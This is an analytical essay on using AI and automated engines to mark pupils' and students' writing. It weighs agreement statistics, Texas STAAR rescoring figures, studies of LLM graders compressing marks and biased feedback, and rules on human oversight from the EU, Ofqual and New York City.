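No More Marking has unusually clear figures on human disagreement because it asks every judge the same simple question. In its method, comparative judgement, a judge picks the better of two pieces of writing, and a statistical model combines thousands of these choices into a scale. Christodoulou and Wheadon, in *The black box of AI assessment*, report that two people judging creative writing make the same choice about 85% of the time. Schools Week gives a figure of 87% for one of the company's Year 7 assessments. Random choices would match 50% of the time, so judges do much better than chance but still disagree on about one pair in seven.

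A short calculation shows how accurate each judge might be. Suppose that one piece in every pair really is better, and that each judge picks it with probability q, independently of the other. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.85

which gives q ≈ 0.92. Each judge would then be wrong about one pair in twelve, and even a perfect judge would agree with a human only 92% of the time. It is therefore unfair to expect a machine to agree with people always.

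For university essays, too, OpRaise notes that two human markers' marks often correlate only moderately and may differ for legitimate academic reasons. This makes it harder to say that a machine's mark is wrong, because the mark it differs from is usually one person's opinion.

### A year of AI judges

In April 2026, a year after No More Marking added AI judges to its assessments, its director of education, Christodoulou, and its chief executive, Wheadon, reported that the AI agrees with human judges about 82–83% of the time. By the same calculation as above, it would pick the better piece in about 88–89% of pairs, slightly less often than a person. The calculation assumes that people and software make mistakes independently. If both tend to prefer longer essays, for example, they will agree more often than their accuracy alone would explain.

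The largest set of figures comes from No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*. Teachers at 177 secondary schools made 133,983 choices between pieces of writing, and the AI made the same choice in 83% of them. Half of the disagreements involved pieces no more than 15 points apart on a scale that runs from about 300 to 700, and only 324 involved a gap of more than 80 points. The company reviewed the largest disagreements and attributed them to teachers pressing the wrong button or struggling with bad handwriting.

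That review offers limited reassurance because the company itself decided who was right, and a review of disagreements cannot find pairs that the teacher and the AI both got wrong. Christodoulou also reviews the top and the weakest essays after each assessment, which might expose some shared mistakes at the ends of the scale but not in the middle. According to No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026), this second review has also found that the software that transcribes handwriting sometimes improves a pupil's writing, and the AI then judges the improved version.

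No More Marking recommends that people make 10% of the judgements, which is enough for a teacher to see every piece twice and check the AI's choices against her own. In the Stratford class, the teacher and the AI agreed on 16 out of 26 pairs (62%), when coin tosses would have given about 13. The company attributes this to the pupils' similar ability, which made many pairs close. That's plausible, but 26 choices are too few to show whether the AI judges well. The overall reliability of 0.88 that the company reports for the class doesn't show this either, because the AI made 90% of the judgements and the figure mostly reflects how consistent it was with itself.

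The marking method seems to matter a great deal. No More Marking's *Updates from our AI assessment projects* reports that when the company asked a language model to mark each piece directly, the results correlated at only 0.5 with the same pupils' scores on another assessment, compared with 0.7 or more for human comparative judgement. Results for comparative judgement are therefore poor evidence for an ordinary LLM grader, which gives marks directly. The school subject also matters, since agreement fell to 77% in the company's first national history assessment.

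The same update compares Year 3 pupils at schools that chose AI judges with pupils at schools that chose human ones. Both groups averaged 493, but the standard deviation was 39 in the AI-judged group and 46 in the human-judged group. The company calls this "not a huge difference". If scores follow a bell curve, though, the difference is large among top scorers, with about 23 in 1,000 human-judged pupils scoring above 585, compared with about 9 in 1,000 AI-judged pupils. The schools were not assigned at random, so their pupils may have differed.

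All these figures come from a company with a product to sell, though it also publishes unfavourable results. Christodoulou and Wheadon acknowledge that the AI still struggles with unusual answers and that they don't yet know how AI judging will change what teachers teach. Their evidence makes a fair case for relying on AI to rank ordinary school writing when people also judge some of it and little depends on a single result.

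### The Texas scoring engine

Much more depends on the marks in Texas, where results on the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) can affect whether a pupil graduates or has to take remedial lessons, and largely determine the state's A–F ratings of schools. The state redesigned the tests to include more written answers, and in December 2023 the Texas Education Agency began marking these with an automated scoring engine. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the agency had trained the engine on 3,000 answers that went through two rounds of human marking. The agency hired about 6,000 temporary markers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year. It says that marking everything by hand would cost another $15–20 million a year and delay the results.

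Texas uses hybrid scoring, in which an automated engine marks every answer first and people then mark at least a quarter of them. According to *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts*, a guide from ESC Region 13, a regional support centre for schools, that quarter includes the low-confidence and unusual answers. Roughly three-quarters of answers keep the engine's mark.

A district or parent who doubts a score can ask for a person to mark the test again. The score cannot fall, and the district pays $50 only if it stays the same. According to a Texas Tribune report carried by KSAT, requests for reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The 2024 figure may count something narrower than the others, since Dallas alone said it had submitted more than 4,600 answers that year. In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 reading scores. Computers had given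 58% of the original marks and people had given 42%.

Computers gave 58% of the marks that turned out too low, but this figure doesn't show whether the engine is more or less reliable than people, mainly because the two mark different kinds of answers. A critic of the engine could point out that 58% is a majority. A defender could reply that computers mark about 75% of the answers, so 58% is less than their share. By that reckoning, a mark given by a person was about twice as likely to go up as one given by the engine (42/25 = 1.68, compared with 58/75 = 0.77).

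Imagine 1,000 answers, of which the engine marks 750 ordinary ones. People mark 100 ordinary ones, sent to them as a random check, and 150 difficult ones that the engine could not score with confidence:

| Who gave the mark | Answers | Marks too low | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine, ordinary answers | 750 | 30 | 4% |
| People, ordinary answers | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| People, difficult answers | 150 | 20 | 13% |

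If the state corrected all 52 low marks, 58% of the corrections would be to the engine's marks and 42% to people's, the same split as in Texas. People would appear to make mistakes about twice as often as the engine (22 in 250, or 9%, against 4%), although they were twice as accurate on ordinary answers. Other invented numbers would give the same split with an engine that was more accurate than people on ordinary answers.

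Districts also choose which tests to submit. They look for scores that seem too low and for pupils just short of the next performance level, because those cases can change a school's rating. In 2026 the state automatically re-marked essays, at no charge, for pupils one point short, and one district said it had therefore submitted tests from pupils two points short. KSAT asked districts around San Antonio for their results. Northside used a statistical model to pick 60 tests from one school, and three pupils reached a higher level. Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City submitted 597 tests, and 144 scores changed. Somerset submitted four, and three scores went up. These rates depend heavily on how each district chose its tests, so they are weak evidence of how often the original marks were wrong.

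Marks that are too high never enter the correction figures, because districts have no reason to question them and the person who re-marks the test could not lower them anyway. An engine could give 100,000 essays a point too many without any effect on these figures.

Marks changed on fewer than 0.5% of all open-ended reading answers in 2026. This is only a minimum for the error rate, because nobody appealed most of the other marks. The 13,300 raised scores equal about 21% of the number of requests, but districts had picked the cases most likely to succeed, so that rate can't be applied to all marks. The rate was 28% in the summer of 2025, with some reviews still to come. It may have fallen because districts began to submit less promising tests and because the free re-marking covered many of the most promising ones.

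One result does suggest a real fault. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reported that Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring and that 85% came back with higher scores, nearly 40% of them by four points or more on a ten-point scale. Across the state, about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted went up. If two markers apply the same standard and differ only by chance, the second should give a higher mark to no more than half of a random set of tests. Districts did not choose tests at random, but rates this high suggest that many original marks were too low. The article doesn't report whether the engine or people gave those marks.

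A group of districts sued over the automated scoring in 2024, and the court ruled against them in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a new mark could show whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right. His point is reasonable, and it applies equally when a person gave the first mark.

In a fair comparison, the engine and ordinary markers would independently mark the same random sample of answers, and an expert panel would decide the correct marks. The Texas Education Agency has done part of this. It checked the engine's marks on a random sample in spring 2024 and concluded that every question met its criteria. It also found that the engine did poorly on the low-confidence answers, which supports the agency's practice of sending them to people. These results are better evidence for relying on the engine than the appeal figures are, although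 the agency was checking its own system.

Texas also made a separate correction to marks that the engine had not given. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* reports that about 27,200 students received extra credit for typed answers consisting of a number, a word or a phrase. Content experts look each year for answers that deserve credit but do not fit the original marking rules, such as "ferst" where the correct answer is "first". Adding these students to the 13,300 raised scores would triple the apparent number of engine errors.

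### Language models and the middle of the scale

The Texas engine was trained on human-marked answers, while an LLM grader is often given only a rubric. Two studies from 2026 suggest that LLM graders are not yet accurate enough to mark university essays.

OpRaise tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology essays that 125 students had written for real assessments at three universities. The researchers tried 27 versions of the prompt with each model and kept the best. They then combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models, and compared the result with the official marks:

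| University | Same degree class | Average gap, out of 100 | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

These results may slightly overstate the models' performance, because the researchers chose the prompts using a fifth of the same essays. Even so, the kappa at Cambridge was close to what would be expected between two human markers, according to OpRaise. A defender of automated marking could reasonably claim that the models nearly matched human markers there, but not at the other two universities. A lecturer elsewhere would not know which of the three universities her own resembled.

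Every model also gave marks closer to the middle of the scale than people did. On average, the models gave several points less to essays that people had marked at 75 and several points more to those marked at 50. The spread of the AI's marks was 47% to 82% of that of the human marks, depending on the model and the university. In University of Cambridge (2026), Deborah Talmi, the psychologist who leads the project, warns that AI grading "underestimates brilliance".

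Averages hide this kind of error, and it does the most harm near grade boundaries. Suppose a grader puts every essay in the right order but moves each mark 40% of the way towards 60. British universities usually award a First at 70 and a pass at 40, with the other classes starting at 50 and 60:

| Human mark | Human class | Grader's mark | Grader's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Fail | 45.6 | Third |
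| 55 | Lower second | 57 | Lower second |
| 62 | Upper second | 61.2 | Upper second |
| 72 | First | 67.2 | Upper second |
| 75 | First | 69 | Upper second |

Both sets of marks average exactly 60. They correlate perfectly, and the typical gap between them is 4.6 marks, smaller than any gap in OpRaise's results. Yet three of the five students get the wrong class, which a university that looked only at the averages would miss. The failing student passes, and the two best students lose their Firsts.

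In this invented example, the university could repair the marks by stretching them out again. That wouldn't work for the real marks, because stretching doesn't change the order of the essays, and the models ordered them differently from the human markers. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two markers put the essays in the same order, was 0.65 at Cambridge and 0.36 at Manchester Metropolitan. This may be partly because style influenced the models' marks. The models tended to give higher marks to longer essays and to those with a wider range of words, features that had almost no relation to the human marks.

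Kay and colleagues, most of them at Cardiff University, found a more severe version of the same pattern. They had ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria. In some conditions the models were given only the rubric, and in others they were also given human marks, with or without the markers' comments. The human marks averaged 66.1. The models' averages ranged from 3.6 points lower to 7.3 points higher, but their marks for individual essays ranged from 24 points below the human mark to 21 above it. The 40-mark difference that Times Higher Education reported for one essay was on a single criterion, the essay's organisation.

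According to the researchers' statistical model, the LLMs would give about 66 to an essay that people had given 50, and about 67 to one that people had given 80, although the first is mediocre and the second outstanding. Kay and colleagues had hoped that students could use ChatGPT to estimate quickly how good a draft was. But a student whose draft deserves a 50 may stop revising if she gets a 66, so late feedback from a person would be better for her.

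Some of the apparent compression in the Cardiff study may come from the human marks. Only one person marked each essay, and the researchers chose essays to cover a wide range of that person's marks. An essay that one marker gives 80 has often had some luck, and a second human marker would probably also give it less. This is less of a problem for OpRaise, which did not choose its essays by mark, but it also had only one person mark each essay.

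The consistency of software can be a disadvantage when marks are averaged. Suppose human markers make random errors, typically of six marks. If nine different people mark a student's nine essays, the typical error in her average is only two marks (6/√9), because the errors partly cancel. If an LLM grader takes five marks off every excellent essay, an excellent student's average will be five marks too low no matter how many essays she writes. Adding a second model may not help much, since OpRaise's three models agreed with each other more closely than with people. A lecturer who reviews the marks might catch some of these errors, but only if people correct a machine's wrong marks.

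Better models may not have this fault. GPT-5.5 was current by the time Kay and colleagues submitted their paper, and the models in the OpRaise report are no longer the newest either. Nobody seems to have repeated either study with a later model. But the fault appears in GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, so a university should test for it before relying on a newer model.

### Comments and marks for different groups of pupils

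The case for relying on automated comments is stronger than for automated marks. Participants in OpRaise's focus groups found it hard to tell AI feedback from human feedback of the same length. A wrong comment also does less harm than a wrong mark, since a pupil can ignore it. But automated comments can vary with what the software knows about the pupil.

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) tested this at Stanford University with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.3 70B and Llama-3.1 8B. They asked each model to comment on 600 eighth-grade essays, then repeated the request with one added sentence about the pupil, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class". The essays stayed the same, so systematic differences in the comments had to come from the added sentence.

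Pupils described as English learners got more corrections of spelling and grammar and less advice on their arguments. High achievers received suggestions for developing their ideas, while low achievers were more likely to get brief corrections. The models praised Black pupils' personal stories and criticised their use of evidence less often than they did for white pupils. Their feedback to girls more often used the word "love" to praise something in the essay.

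To measure these shifts, the researchers counted how often the 20 words most typical of the comments for each group appeared. These words made up about 1.0% of the comments when pupils were not described and 2.9% when they were described as Black. For English learners, the share rose from 4.9% to 8.7%. Because the researchers picked the words from the same comments they then measured, some increase was almost inevitable. The examples are more persuasive than the percentages, and they show a pupil losing advice on her argument because of a label. The study did not test marks or measure whether pupils learned less as a result of the changed comments. Sparks (2026) points out in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race* that the study also left out newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

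Human teachers have similar habits. Tan and colleagues cite research in which teachers, especially white teachers, gave minority pupils more praise and less criticism. A defender of automated feedback could argue that software is easier to correct, because a school can withhold a pupil's race from the software but not from her teacher. The Stanford results partly support this, since the effects were smaller and less consistent when the researchers gave the models only a name associated with a particular group, such as Lakisha or Juan.

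An automated grader can mark down some groups more than others even when pupils' identities are withheld. FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays* reports that researchers at ETS, a large American testing organisation, had GPT-4o mark 13,121 essays on a six-point scale without any information about the writers. It marked Asian American pupils about 1.1 points lower than human markers had, and white, Black and Hispanic pupils about 0.9 points lower. The researchers did not know why. One possible reason is that Asian American pupils had the highest human marks on average, and GPT-4o gave only three sixes, whereas the human markers had given 732. A grader that undervalues the best essays will mark down groups that write more of them by a larger amount on average. Researchers could check this explanation by comparing only essays that had received the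 same human mark. If the gap disappeared, the grader's use of the top of the scale would need fixing, and hiding pupils' names would make no difference.

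## The view that a person must check or make every judgement of a pupil

Many teachers and regulators think a person must answer for every judgement of a pupil, however well the software performs, because even an accurate mark can leave the pupil with nobody to ask about it. Some would let software propose a mark as long as a teacher decides whether to give it, while others would have a person make the whole judgement.

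### Software that proposes and a teacher who decides

Swanson (2026), an engineering teacher, adopted this arrangement after trying a more automatic one. In *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, he describes returning from two days of school trips to about 450 ungraded assignments. He used to mark such piles "credit or no credit", so a pupil who had practised something wrongly never found out. He built a tool that graded work against his rubric and could send the grade and a comment straight to the pupil. A pupil later told Swanson that he had redone an assignment because of an encouraging comment. The comment was accurate, but Swanson had never seen it, and the pupil thought his teacher had written it. In April 2026 Swanson removed the automatic return, and he now edits, rejects or approves each draft before a pupil sees it.

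Having a person check the software's marks is meant to keep most of its speed. An English teacher in the Washington pilot told Tian and colleagues that she usually took two to three weeks to grade writing. But Williamson warns in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a January 2026 working paper for England's exams regulator, Ofqual, that it is hard to add human review without losing the time saved. Examiners spend most of their time reading and write very little, so a proposed mark saves them almost no time if they still have to read every answer.

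A teacher who also writes comments has more to gain. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, imagines an instructor with 50 essays of 1,500 words who writes 200 words of feedback on each. That makes 75,000 words to read and 10,000 to write. Suppose she reads 250 words a minute and composes 25:

| What the instructor does | Essays | Comments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
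| Reads the essays and writes the comments | 5 h | 6 h 40 min | 11 h 40 min |
| Reads the essays and the software's draft comments | 5 h | 40 min | 5 h 40 min |
| Reads only the draft comments | none | 40 min | 40 min |

A full check would roughly halve the teacher's work, not counting any time she spends correcting drafts. Skipping the essays would save her another five hours, and a student could not easily tell from the comments that she hadn't read the essay.

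Accountability here means that someone can explain a mark, correct it and take the blame if it was careless. Swanson thinks a pupil who asks why he got a grade deserves a better answer than that the system gave it. The point also has legal weight in English and Welsh universities, where the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews students' complaints, may not second-guess academic judgement. Jim Dickinson argues in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) that universities' protection from such challenges depends on an expert having looked at the work and formed a view. A student can still dispute whether anyone did this.

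Dickinson cites the case of an MBA student who claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The adjudicator found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account of the marking than to detection software. A marker who had only approved feedback drafted by AI could give only a weaker account.

A teacher also has information about her pupils that the software usually lacks. The engineering teacher in the Washington pilot complained that the AI had applied standards beyond his pupils' current skill level. He knew what they had covered, which made him a better judge of what advice they could use. This is a good reason for teachers to control comments, but it is less convincing for marks. Williamson points out that fair marking requires markers to apply the criteria the same way to every candidate. Exam markers usually don't meet the pupils, and most people think that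 makes their marks fairer.

The last argument for this view concerns the right to appeal. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs in January 2026 that AI was not ready to be the sole marker because it still makes mistakes and is hard to challenge, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*. Students can now ask for a second human review. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports his warning that such appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker. Texas does let families ask for a person to re-mark an answer that the engine scored, but that person has no human first marker to ask about the original judgement.

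Swanson found that his pupils were more willing to challenge the AI's grades than his own. A few times the tool took off points because a screenshot had cut off part of the page or the writing was too faint. Pupils complained, and he gave the points back. This is one teacher's impression of a tool he built, and pupils have little reason to report a grade that is too high. Still, it suggests that pupils who would be afraid to tell a teacher she was wrong can find it easier to appeal a grade proposed by an AI.

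### What the rules require of the checker

The European Union's AI Act puts heavier duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes", even when the results are used only to steer a pupil's learning (Limante, 2026, in *AI in Education*). A grading system stays in this class even if a teacher has the final say. The European Commission gives the example of software that analyses assignments and proposes grades that count towards a final evaluation. It also describes a learning assistant whose reports teachers use when they decide grades.

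In the Commission's examples, whether a tool is high-risk depends largely on whether its output contributes to a grade. The Commission treats a pronunciation tool whose feedback only the pupil uses differently from an assistant that reports to the teacher. On this reasoning, a classroom robot that runs a practice quiz would probably not be subject to the high-risk duties, but it might be if the teacher put its scores in her gradebook. The Commission also makes exceptions for narrow tasks, such as averaging grades, and for software that looks for inconsistencies in marks teachers have already given.

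The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the Act's article on human oversight, requires the maker of a high-risk system to build it so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. She must also be able to stay aware of her own possible tendency to rely on the system automatically or too much. The article's term for this tendency is automation bias, which in this legal sense also covers complacency.

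These duties fall mainly on the company that makes the grader. Article 26 requires the school or other organisation using the grader to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a teacher to read every essay or to mark it before seeing the software's mark. Article 14 requires two people to verify results only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera.

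The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed these duties for education systems to 2 December 2027, as Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* explains. Older accounts that give August 2026 are out of date.

England's rules for exams are stricter. Ofqual (2024) confirmed that an exam board may not use AI as the sole marker of a student's work, because its rules require human judgement in marking decisions. It also worried that bias, mistakes and a lack of transparency would make results unfair. The rule rests on the definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking" (quoted in Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*). Ofqual (2026) repeated in January that AI was "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. It updated its policy in July but said its regulatory approach was unchanged,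 in a notice passed on by the teachers' association BATOD.

Texas's system would therefore probably break Ofqual's rules, since about three-quarters of written answers there keep the engine's mark without a person having judged them. The rules are less clear about how much a person would have to do. The definition of an assessor includes someone who reviews marking, but a review can mean reading the whole answer or glancing at a score. Williamson writes that using AI as "sole or primary marker" would not comply, so adding some human marking would not always be enough, but she leaves open how much human involvement accountability requires.

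Ofqual does not regulate everyday marking in schools. In June 2025, the Department for Education issued guidance that let teachers use AI for low-stakes marking, such as quizzes and homework, as long as they checked the results. England's rules are thus fairly permissive for homework and strict for public exams, which makes sense if the harm from a wrong mark matters most.

Under New York City's guidance of March 2026, the educator of record determines what a student knows and AI-generated data is "advisory only", according to BK Reader's *NYC Sets Limits on AI Use for Teachers*. The guidance is easy to misread as a ban on using AI to grade, which is how Government Technology's *NYC Schools Prohibit AI for Grading, Discipline, IEPs* reported it. A ban would prevent a teacher in the city from using a tool like Swanson's. The advisory rule would perhaps allow it if she made the decision herself,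 though anchoring could still sway her.

The city added a one-year moratorium for 2026–27 on pupils' own use of generative AI, from the youngest classes to eighth grade. It affects nearly 600,000 pupils, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Under the moratorium, software presumably could not send AI comments directly to a seventh-grader but could still draft them for her teacher.

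Ofqual and the European Commission are both more accepting of software that checks a teacher's marks than of software that proposes marks for a teacher to check. Ofqual supports trials of AI in quality assurance, and the Commission's exception for finding inconsistencies covers much the same use. This preference makes sense because a teacher who marks an essay before the software flags it has already formed her own opinion, which she may never do if she starts from a proposed mark. She could still defer too much to the software, though, by changing a correct mark because the software flagged it.

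### Refusing to delegate the judgement

Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, set out the best-known objections to robot teachers in *Should we welcome robot teachers?* (2016). She worried about privacy, about deception and children's attachment to robots, and about robots that control children or make decisions about them. She concluded that there were good reasons not to welcome robots as full teachers, but allowed a limited exception for robots that offer children an educational experience they could not otherwise have.

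Sharkey's objection to robots that make decisions about children applies most directly to assessment. To judge a child fairly, a teacher often has to understand what the child meant and why she acted as she did. A pupil who gives a silly answer may be confused, bored or upset, and each needs a different response, but a robot that registers only the wrong answer will treat all three the same way. Much marking does not need this understanding, however. A marker can check the spelling of "necessary" without knowing the child's mood, and an examiner can mark an essay by a child he has never met. The objection is therefore much stronger against a robot that disciplines pupils or decides their futures than against one that runs a spelling drill.

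Deception is a problem for software as well as robots. Swanson's pupil took encouragement from praise that no person had given him, although nobody had meant to mislead him. A school can largely solve this by telling pupils who wrote what. Swanson recommends saying plainly that AI drafts the comments and a teacher reviews them, because pupils learn very little from "AI may be used". Honesty need not make a robot less useful, since pupils in the Chicago trial also learned from the robot that said it had no feelings.

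*The case of classroom robots* (Serholt and colleagues, 2017) reports what worried teachers in focus groups in three European countries. Their concerns included responsibility, respect, pupils' dependence on the robot and the loss of teachers' skill. These concerns are about possible rather than observed harm, but several apply equally to automated graders.

A robot cannot take responsibility for a bad judgement, so the teacher may get the blame for something she didn't decide. The school could take responsibility instead, as it already does when a machine marks a multiple-choice test. If the answer key is wrong, someone can find the mistake and correct every affected mark. This works less well for an LLM grader. Williamson notes that even experts struggle to explain how such a model produced a particular output, so a school may be willing to take responsibility for a mark but unable to explain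 it.

Respect is harder to define. A pupil who has spent a week on a story may reasonably feel that someone ought to read it, and an accurate comment from software doesn't meet that expectation. Copeland makes the related argument that feedback is one of the main ways university students benefit from an instructor's expertise, and that they lose this benefit if the instructor hardly engages with the comments she sends. But overworked teachers don't always read the story either. Swanson's pupils used to get a tick for their daily work, and it is not clear that a tick from a teacher shows more respect than a detailed comment the teacher has checked.

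Pupils might also come to depend on a machine to tell them whether their work is good. If a child can always get an instant verdict, she has less reason to learn to judge her own draft. She could depend on a teacher in the same way, but a teacher isn't always available and can choose not to give a verdict. The Washington pilot gives little sign of heavy use, since on average only 8.7% of students submitted work more than once. But some teachers did not allow resubmission, and only two weeks of the pilot focused on grading, so it can't show how a year of instant feedback would affect pupils.

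The loss of teachers' skill is the most serious worry for people who want a teacher to check the software. Williamson also lists a loss of assessment expertise among the risks of reducing human marking. Teachers learn what a good essay looks like partly by marking hundreds of them, and a new teacher who has only edited an AI's draft assessments may not be able to tell when one is wrong. Checking would then get worse as teachers relied more on the software. A school could prevent this by having every teacher mark some work unaided, though that would take up some of the time saved.

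One general reply to people who would refuse automated marking altogether is that humans are biased and inconsistent too. Markers disagree with one another, and teachers have been found to praise and criticise some groups of pupils differently. In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association, a trade body that promotes technology in assessment, points to fatigue and to markers whose standards drift. It cites a project in which AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks on more than 91% of tens of thousands of responses, though the figure means little without knowing how hard the questions were. The reply is a good answer to someone who assumes that human marks are fairer, but not to someone who thinks a pupil is owed a person's judgement even if a machine's would be more accurate.

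The other reply is that pupils get less feedback when teachers refuse help. A teacher with 450 assignments will not write 450 careful comments by hand. Pupils will go without those comments unless the school hires more teachers or sets less work, as a critic might say it should. Sharkey's own exception may apply here, since a comment that no teacher has time to write is arguably something the pupil could not otherwise have.

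A school could also let software comment on drafts and leave all marks to people. Tian and colleagues cite an experiment by Butler and Nisan (1986) in which sixth-graders who received comments without grades were more motivated and did better than those who received grades. Pupils might therefore lose little if the software gave no marks. In pilots with 38 institutions, Jisc, a British technology body for colleges and universities, found that feedback meant to help students improve was the most effective and least risky use of the tools (FE News, *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach*). A comment is also a judgement, so this compromise would not satisfy someone who objects to any machine judging a child.

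### The claim that the checker notices errors and acts on them

Letting software propose marks protects pupils only if teachers notice its errors and correct them. This is an empirical claim, and it has three parts. The teacher has to look at the pupil's work, see that the proposed mark is wrong, and change it. Let r be the share of wrongly marked scripts that she reads, n the share of those errors that she notices, and a the share of noticed errors that she corrects. Her over-reliance is then

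o = 1 − r·n·a

If a teacher reads 80% of the scripts, notices 70% of the wrong marks in them and corrects 80% of those she notices, she corrects about 45% of all the wrong marks (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.448). If the school made her read every script, she would correct 56%, and the other 44% would still reach pupils.

Complacency lowers r, anchoring can lower n, and automation bias can lower a. A teacher may also leave an error uncorrected because changing it means more work or an awkward explanation.

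The rules mostly help a teacher correct errors she has already found. Article 14 of the EU AI Act lets her reverse a mark, and New York's rule makes AI data only advisory. Article 14 should also help her notice errors, because it requires the maker to explain the system's limits. But neither rule sets how many scripts she must read. A school could set that number, though it would then have to give her time to read them.

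Checking may not work well without more help. Wonkhe quotes warnings from Ofqual's working paper that people may anchor on the AI's mark, review it uncritically, or be worse at checking than at marking from scratch. In the Jisc pilots, it proved hard to keep a person properly involved. In an experiment in Greece, teachers corrected some wrong marks less readily when they thought an AI had given them.

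A teacher who refuses the software avoids these problems because she has no proposed mark to defer to. But nobody checks her marks unless a colleague has time to reread the essays.

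## Do teachers correct a machine's wrong mark?

In the main experiment on this question, teachers who saw a wrong mark only partly corrected it. When the mark was too low, they raised it slightly less if they thought AI had given it. A smaller experiment suggests that people who teach also reject many of an AI's correct judgements, which can reduce accuracy more than missing its errors does.

### The experiment in Greece

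In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) recruited 1,339 working teachers across Greece for an online survey that typically took about seven minutes. Each teacher saw one pupil's answer to an exercise in her own subject, such as mathematics or Ancient Greek, and a checklist showing which of the answer's five parts were correct. She also saw a mark of 5 out of 10 that someone had supposedly already given, and then entered the mark she thought the answer deserved.

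The mark of 5 was always wrong. About half of the teachers saw work with four of its five parts correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. The rest saw work with only one part correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers randomly told teachers that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. Since the mark was the same under both labels, anchoring on it cannot explain any difference between the colleague and AI groups.

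The outcome was the grading fairness gap:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, whichever script she saw. If she raised it to 7 when the fair mark was 8, her gap was 1. The average gaps were:

| Suggested mark of 5 | Label: colleague | Label: AI | Adjusted difference | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 | 0.104 to 0.496 | 0.003 |
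| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 | −0.627 to 0.412 | 0.685 |

If the AI label had no effect on how teachers treat harsh marks, a difference this large would turn up by chance about three times in a thousand. The researchers detected no difference for lenient marks.

Most accounts of the experiment report that the gap was 22% larger for harsh marks from AI. That figure is the difference after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, age, education and several other characteristics, divided by the average gap under the colleague label (0.300/1.384). The unadjusted difference between the two averages is 0.200, or 14%. It is a little surprising that the adjustment raised the estimate by half, because random assignment should make the groups similar. Both figures fall within the interval, but 22% is the higher of two reasonable estimates. The 22% figure does not mean that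 22% of teachers deferred to the AI, or that teachers missed 22% more errors.

The AI label made only a small difference to the marks. A pupil who deserved an 8 was given a false 5. Teachers restored about 1.6 of the three missing points on average when they thought a colleague had proposed the mark, and about 1.4 when they thought AI had. Most of the uncorrected error therefore remained under both labels, and a school would recover little of it by having colleagues propose marks instead of software. Teachers also deferred only partly, whereas everyone in the main test of the Georgia Tech evacuation followed the robot.

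Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to anchoring, because teachers under both labels tended to stay near the mark they had seen. That's plausible, but no group marked the work without seeing a 5 first. Some teachers may have thought four correct parts out of five deserved a 7.

Teachers corrected lenient marks less fully than harsh ones. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they corrected overly generous marks "equally well" whoever had given them. That holds for the comparison between labels, but the remaining gap still averaged more than 1.8 points, compared with 3 if a teacher had changed nothing. Teachers may have been reluctant to give a pupil a 2, or thought the partial answer was worth more. As in Texas, appeals are also less likely to reveal lenient errors.

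The AI label's effect on harsh marks is better established than the claim that the label matters only for harsh marks. The interval for lenient marks includes an effect of 0.3, so the experiment could have missed one of that size. The adjusted differences for harsh and lenient marks are 0.41 apart. A rough calculation from the published intervals, which treats the two sets of teachers as independent, gives this gap a standard error of about 0.28, which would make it weak evidence. Goulas and colleagues report that the gap is statistically significant when they analyse all the teachers in one model, which can use information that the rough calculation leaves out.

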